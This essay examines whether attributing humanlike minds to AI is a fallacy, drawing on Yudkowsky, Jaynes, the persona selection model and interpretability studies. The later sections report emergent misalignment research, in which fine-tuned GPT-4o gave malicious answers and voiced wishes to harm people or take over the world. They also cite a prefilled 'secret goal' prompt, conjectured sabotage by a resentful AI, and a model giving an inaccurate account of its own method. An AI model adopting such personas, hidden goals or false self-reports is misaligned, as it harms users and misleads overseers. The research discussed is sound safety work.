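Telling people to think of God as radically different from a human did not help. Giving them a specific description to consult nearly eliminated the error, although Barrett and Keil cautioned that people don't usually think about such beings by reading slowly and carefully.

Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, argued that the wording of the stories had prompted the mistakes. "Though God was answering another prayer" implies that answering two at once would be difficult, and "before long" suggests a delay before God helped the boy. On his account, the students gave God human limits because the ordinary meaning of the words implied them. The Uncomp stories kept most of this wording, so the objection applies to them too. It cannot be the whole explanation, since the readers of Mog, Beebo and Swek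 met similar wording and mostly resisted it, but Westh replied that the written descriptions of all three strongly cued readers against assuming such limits. He proposed removing the leading words from the stories to see how much of the effect remained.

The experiments also measured only a few kinds of human limit, mostly of attention, the senses and location. Students gave Uncomp a narrow focus, but the experiments didn't test whether they also gave it human desires, the trait at issue in both the magazine cover and Yudkowsky's warning about AI. The study does support his more general point that a correct belief about a strange mind may have little influence on how people imagine it.

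### Two errors in one picture

Yudkowsky's example conflates two mistakes. One is treating a relation as a property, as when someone thinks attractiveness belongs to the woman alone. The other is predicting another mind by consulting one's own. John_O, a commenter on the 2008 post, rightly thought them "quite different", since each can occur without the other.

Someone who thinks that sweetness is in the sugar, and not in how a tongue and brain respond to it, makes the first mistake without predicting anybody's behaviour. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton came across the second when he surveyed people about their mental imagery and found that some saw vivid pictures in their heads while others saw none. According to the blogger Yvain, quoted by Econlib (2012), both groups had assumed that everyone else was like them. Yvain called this the "typical mind fallacy", a name he took from a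 former professor. The people in Galton's survey had generalised from their own minds, but they hadn't mistaken a mental picture for a feature of the world.

Correcting one mistake therefore doesn't correct the other. An artist could understand that attractiveness depends on the observer and still assume that the alien's tastes resemble his own. Conversely, as John_O pointed out, an alien may fail to perceive a property that is real. Many flowers, for example, have ultraviolet markings that bees can see but humans can't.

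One contributor to a LessWrong thread, *Examples of the Mind Projection Fallacy?*, had realised that two people might have different inner experiences of the colour they both call red, but still made the mistake of assuming that everyone had the same favourite experience. Purple seemed so obviously the best colour to the contributor that people who named another favourite must have grown up calling the same experience by a different name.

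The 2006 draft gives both explanations for the magazine cover: that the artist was thinking about the dress and not about the alien, and that the picture may have come from the artist querying his own brain. The 2008 post keeps only the first. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, in the book's online supplement, returns to the covers and relies mainly on the second explanation. On this account, the artists imagined being the alien and finding the woman attractive, so the scene did not seem absurd to them, whereas an alien wanting to mate with a pine tree would have. The page also mentions in passing the idea that beautiful women are "just inherently attractive", but it does not use Jaynes's term.

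The second explanation is more useful for AI. The supplement's example is the claim that future AIs will resent having worked without pay and turn on humanity in revenge. People who believe this have imagined how they would feel in the machine's position. Yudkowsky and Soares share the argument's gloomy conclusion but reject the argument, because an AI can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that makes humans vengeful. The first mistake also matters, because someone who thinks a goal is pointless in the way a stone is heavy will not ask who finds it pointless, and will not expect an intelligent machine to pursue it.

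### Whether the extension is a fair one

Several readers of the 2008 post thought Yudkowsky had misread the covers. They argued that publishers used attractive women to sell magazines to human buyers, and that the alien might have wanted the woman for food or slave labour. They said the alien never carries off a cow because nobody would worry much about a cow. If these readers are right, the artists understood their audience well and made no mistake about aliens. Yudkowsky had no evidence of what the artists were thinking, and he and Soares say that their own version is a guess. The objection fails for stories in which the alien clearly desires the woman, as one reader granted about King Kong. The cover is best taken as an illustration of how the mistake would work, and Barrett and Keil's students are better evidence that people make one like it.

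Jaynes's own example of the weather gods supports the extension better. He wrote that people who knew nothing of physical law but were aware of their own will naturally asked "Who is causing it?", where a physicist would ask what was causing it. They answered with gods who had human consciousness and volition, plus the power to move things by thought. This is anthropomorphism, so Jaynes's account included the idea from the start.

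Yudkowsky told much the same story about Thor a few months before his draft, in an article from the second quarter of 2006. He asked why people had thought of thunder gods before they thought of electromagnetism. Maxwell's equations are far simpler than a human brain, but they take much longer to explain. This is because people take the complexity of minds for granted, so an angry god feels like a simple hypothesis to anyone who has been angry.

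The parallel is limited because believers in a storm god were wrong that the storm had a mind, whereas an AI that plans and answers questions does have something that functions as one. How much it resembles a human mind is an open question. Someone who observes that an AI behaves like a human in some respect, and provisionally expects it to continue, may be mistaken but is holding the kind of hypothesis that Jaynes exempted.

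### What the term has come to mean

Other writers adopted Yudkowsky's usage. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox described the tendency to credit non-human intelligences with humanlike minds as a type of mind projection fallacy. Many other people who write about AI also use the term to cover anthropomorphism.

LessWrong's definition has stayed closer to Jaynes's. An early version, in the LessWrong Wiki's *Mind projection fallacy*, credits him with the term and describes the fallacy as a failure to tell claims about belief from claims about reality. In the version of 19 February 2025, which the mirror site GreaterWrong reproduces, the fallacy is to expect "an overly direct resemblance" between the mind's intuitive language and the language of physical reality, like thinking that a territory will fold up and fit in a pocket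 because its map does. That version's main example is a tossed and covered coin, like the one in *Probability is in the Mind*.

The 2025 definition covers Woman.sexiness, because the intuitive label "sexiness" corresponds to nothing so simple in the woman herself. It does not mention other minds, and it does not cover the artist who imagines himself as the alien or the person who expects a machine to want revenge. It also includes the unqualified claim that "Uncertainty is in the mind, not in reality", which is true of the covered coin but is assumed without argument for a radium atom.

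## How far the warning holds for AI trained on human writing

Yudkowsky wrote his warning in 2006, more than a decade before companies began training AI on much of the internet's text. He based it on a map of "mind design space", the space of all possible minds. A tiny circle in one corner holds all humans, inside a slightly larger circle that holds all biological life, and minds in general fill the rest. Two AI designs, he wrote, might have less in common than a person and a petunia. People and petunias share ancestors, and their cells make energy with nearly the same molecular machinery, but two AI programs don't have to share anything like that. In his view, the size of this space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

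The map supports the claim that being intelligent does not make a mind humanlike, but it does not show where a particular AI lies. Nearly all of the 141 trillion possible strings of ten letters are gibberish, but nobody expects to find gibberish in a dictionary. People know not only that a language model is "an intelligence" but also that its developers trained it to predict text, most of it written by humans.

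### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn equally against mechanomorphism, by which they mean assuming that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine. (The word used to mean the reverse. As Capraro (2026) recounts in *LLMorphism*, a writer named Waters introduced it in 1948 for the habit of describing humans as if they were machines.)

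Their main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In 1989 an interviewer asked him whether a computer would ever be world champion. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" he replied, and asked whether anyone could picture a machine writing a novel. In the first game of his February 1996 match against IBM's Deep Blue, the computer pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move", because he had thought computers could not judge the long-term effects of a change in pawn structure. He won that match and lost the rematch in 1997.

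Deep Blue scored chess positions in a fairly simple way and searched through enormous numbers of them. The search revealed the long-term effects of pawn structure, even though Deep Blue had no intuitive sense of it. A human player who stopped caring about winning would play badly, but Deep Blue had no passion for chess and its method did not require any.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that Kasparov pictured a chess machine as a human player without the intuitive parts. They therefore treat anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism as one fallacy, which rests on the premise that any mind that works must work like a human's. This premise leads people who see that a machine works to infer that it is humanlike, and people who are sure it isn't humanlike to infer that it can't work. Deep Blue is a counterexample to the premise and to both inferences.

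Kasparov's prediction also resembles form (B) of Jaynes's fallacy, in which people mistake their own ignorance for a fact about nature. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about him, he could not imagine how a machine would find inspired moves, and concluded that no machine would.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument about a vengeful unpaid AI even though it supports their own conclusion. They also reject a story in which an AI carries on with some task until it wipes out humanity, never realising that people wanted something else. They think an AI that was good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant, but they fear it would not care.

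### Which minds training produces

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its code and understood it in detail. Developers of a language model instead run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, so a lot depends on which minds that process tends to produce. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) called the picture of mind space "extremely misleading" on this point.

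Pope argued that real data with many dimensions almost always cluster in thin strands, with vast gaps in between, instead of filling the space available to them. He expected the same of the minds that people could build in the near future. In one experiment he cited, researchers trained an image classifier within a 40-dimensional slice of a space with nearly 30 million dimensions.

That experiment suggests that similar training produces similar networks, but they could all still be nothing like a human. Pope had two other reasons to expect AI systems to resemble humans. One was that brains and AI systems learn in much the same way, mostly by prediction, with relatively little learning from reward. The other was that developers take most of their training data from human text. The first reason is weaker than it was in 2023, because developers now do far more training by reward. The second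 still applies to every major language model.

In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky objected that Pope had chosen to answer an unrehearsed podcast for a lay audience, and told him to respond to an item from the essay "A List of Lethalities" instead. The complaint is fair for much of the post but not for this part, because the 2006 draft relies on the same picture of mind space as the podcast.

### The Assistant as a character

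Three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have since given the argument from human text a more definite form. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a good prediction of a story or a quarrel on a web forum has to reflect what the people involved believe and want. In pre-training, the phase in which a network learns to predict text, the network therefore learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". On this account, the further training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the network has already learned. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel.

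They point to behaviour that developers had no evident reason to train for. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and seemed to make worse decisions when it did.

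In another of their examples, someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover. People have written a great deal about inhuman machines, so what a model picks up from human writing need not be a human trait.

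Some mistakes seem to count against the theory. Models capable of advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the network's limitations, just as a character in a novel might say that water boils at 50°C because the author thinks so. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any behaviour fits if we attribute humanlike behaviour to the character and strange behaviour to the network's limitations.

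The theory also changes the argument about the unpaid AI, because it supplies the "further argument" that Yudkowsky and Soares said was needed before anyone could assume humanlike emotions in a machine. Marks and colleagues argue that if the network represents the Assistant as humanlike, and as forced to do menial work without its consent, it may also represent the Assistant as resentful, and the resulting system might sabotage its developer. This could happen without the neural circuitry that makes humans vengeful. The argument is still a conjecture. Marks and colleagues had not seen Claude Opus 4.6 express resentment toward Anthropic, though they had seen it express discomfort with being a commercial product.

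### Dismissing a mind too quickly

Some critics think it is always a mistake to attribute beliefs or desires to a language model. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examined two of these critics' arguments and found neither decisive.

One argument that language models memorise rather than reason is that their performance is erratic. A student who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's has probably memorised the answers, and language models can look like that student. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. But people make a similar mistake, and nobody concludes that they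 cannot reason. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Other failures have little to do with reasoning. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may have received the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters.

The other argument is that a model only predicts the next word, so we need not suppose it believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that two explanations can both be true, just as a person's action can be explained in terms of both neurons and reasons. Predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is ..." is also a problem in logic, so training in prediction could teach a model to reason. They concede that the argument is stronger against consciousness, because a model trained on countless human descriptions of feelings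 would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. They therefore accept cautious talk of beliefs and desires, in a sense that requires only internal states with the right content and effects, and recommend more caution about experience.

A critic who concludes that multiplying matrices can't amount to a belief because they can't imagine how it could is repeating Kasparov's mistake and projecting a limit of their own imagination onto the machine. Someone who has a theory of what belief requires, and argues that language models don't meet those requirements, isn't making this mistake, even if the theory is wrong.

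*Deflating Deflationism* is least convincing in its starting point, which treats people's readiness to see minds in language models as some evidence, open to revision, about what words like "belief" properly cover. But people have also seen minds in storms, and Barrett and Keil's students remembered a computer as having human limits when it had none. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds, and call it "linguistic pareidolia". They add that some attributions may still be correct, and that each capacity needs its own evidence.

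### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can get some of that evidence by looking inside a model. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, answered "36+59=". They broke its internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear in response to a particular thing, and worked out which features influenced which others.

Two pathways ran in parallel. One estimated the answer's size and led to a feature for sums near 92. The other handled only the last digits, using a feature that acted like an entry in a memorised table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

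The researchers then asked the model how it had reached its answer. The model's response described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in the activity that produced the answer.

The table entry was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. It predicted 1995, and the entry for 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the entry helped to produce the answer.

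The experiment shows that a model can describe its own method just as a person would and still be wrong. It used one model and mostly simple sums, so it doesn't show that such descriptions are always wrong. The model's method also partly resembled human methods, since people memorise single-digit sums and estimate totals too. The persona theory would predict the false explanation, because it is what a person would say. The model had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and only the explanation closely followed human practice.

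Correct answers can be just as misleading about the method behind them. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network, studied by Quirke and Barez, that added five-digit numbers but failed in rare cases such as 77778 + 22222, where a 1 has to carry through several digits in a row. Someone who tested it only on ordinary sums would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

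### Insecure code and the villain

In the same year, Betley and colleagues found that a little training on one narrow task could make a model misbehave on many unrelated ones. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when they used secure code, or insecure code presented as educational.

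The educational version is the most informative because its code was just as insecure. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who supplies them for a lesson. If training pushes the Assistant toward the kind of character who would give the answers in the training data, the two versions should have different effects, and they did.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The team compared the activity of 2.1 million of the model's internal features before and after such training. They selected the 1,000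 whose activity had risen most, and from those the ten that had most control over the bad behaviour.

The most powerful of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made such answers less common. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran similar experiments on four models whose weights are public. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

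Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by rewarding models for their own wrong answers, without showing them any bad answers to copy. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, they took this as a sign that the training drew on something already in the model. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

So features that a network learned from human writing can cause broad changes in its behaviour, which is good evidence for the opposing case. But this doesn't show that a villain's feelings or motives produce the answers. Nor would people have predicted the result by imagining what they would do themselves, since a programmer who spent a month writing insecure code would not normally start recommending bank robbery. To predict emergent misalignment, one has to ask what sort of character usually says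 such things in text, and the answer sometimes differs from what one would do oneself.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility of a rival explanation, in which the training damages a network's ability to keep its characters distinct rather than moving the Assistant toward a bad one. It proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while preserving the way it answers in the role of other characters, and seeing whether the Assistant still turns malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) favours a persona explanation but notes two other accounts that involve no persona. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it will account for everything the model does.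 Wang and colleagues found that different training sets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature.

### Humanlike output and humanlike causes

Capraro argues that similar language does not entail similar thinking. That is true, but evidence does not have to entail a conclusion in order to support it. Let H be the hypothesis that some humanlike process causes a piece of behaviour, and E the observation of that behaviour. Bayes' theorem then gives

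odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H).

A model trained to imitate human writing can be expected to write movingly about loneliness whether or not anything like loneliness lies behind it. If the probability of such writing is 0.99 with loneliness and 0.95 without it, seeing the writing raises the odds of loneliness by only about 4 per cent. The difference between the results of training on insecure code presented as educational and on the same kind of code left unexplained is much stronger evidence that the model organises its behaviour around characters, because few other theories would have predicted it.

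How humanlike a model is can also vary from trait to trait. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its arithmetic as a person would, but mostly used a different method. GPT-4o's malice depended on a feature that also responded to human villains, so at the level of that feature, the cause resembled something in human writing. Neither experiment can show whether a model is humanlike overall.

### Whether the likeness would last

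Even if an AI really is like people in some way, further training might change that. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about the network, from an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own to a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could one day take it off. They are unsure which view is closest to the truth.

One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of the first view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the user gives the result, and the model has to continue the user's words. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across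 50 variations of the message, the network before Assistant training typically gave heads and tails about equal chances. The Assistant training had therefore changed the model's predictions even when the user was speaking. Perhaps the network had acquired preferences of its own, or perhaps the Assistant's traits had spread to the other characters it plays.

More training by reward could take a model further from its human sources. Networks that start from random numbers have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games, so whatever goal-directed behaviour they have cannot come from characters in human writing. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training by reward would give language models more opportunity to develop this way, especially in work that no human character has ever done, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. Their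 impression, which they had not tested by measurement, was that their theory had not become less useful during 2025, when developers substantially expanded such training.

Pope and his critics also disagreed about how an AI would act in conditions unlike its training. Yudkowsky often uses the example of ice cream. Humans evolved to like sugar and fat when these came in fruit and meat, then invented a food their ancestors had never encountered. Pope replied that people come to crave ice cream only because eating it is rewarding, so developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. A commenter answered that an AI might never take a certain bad action in training but still discover it later, under different conditions. Human writing may shape what an AI does in situations people have written about, but it is much less clear what the AI would do in situations nobody has described.
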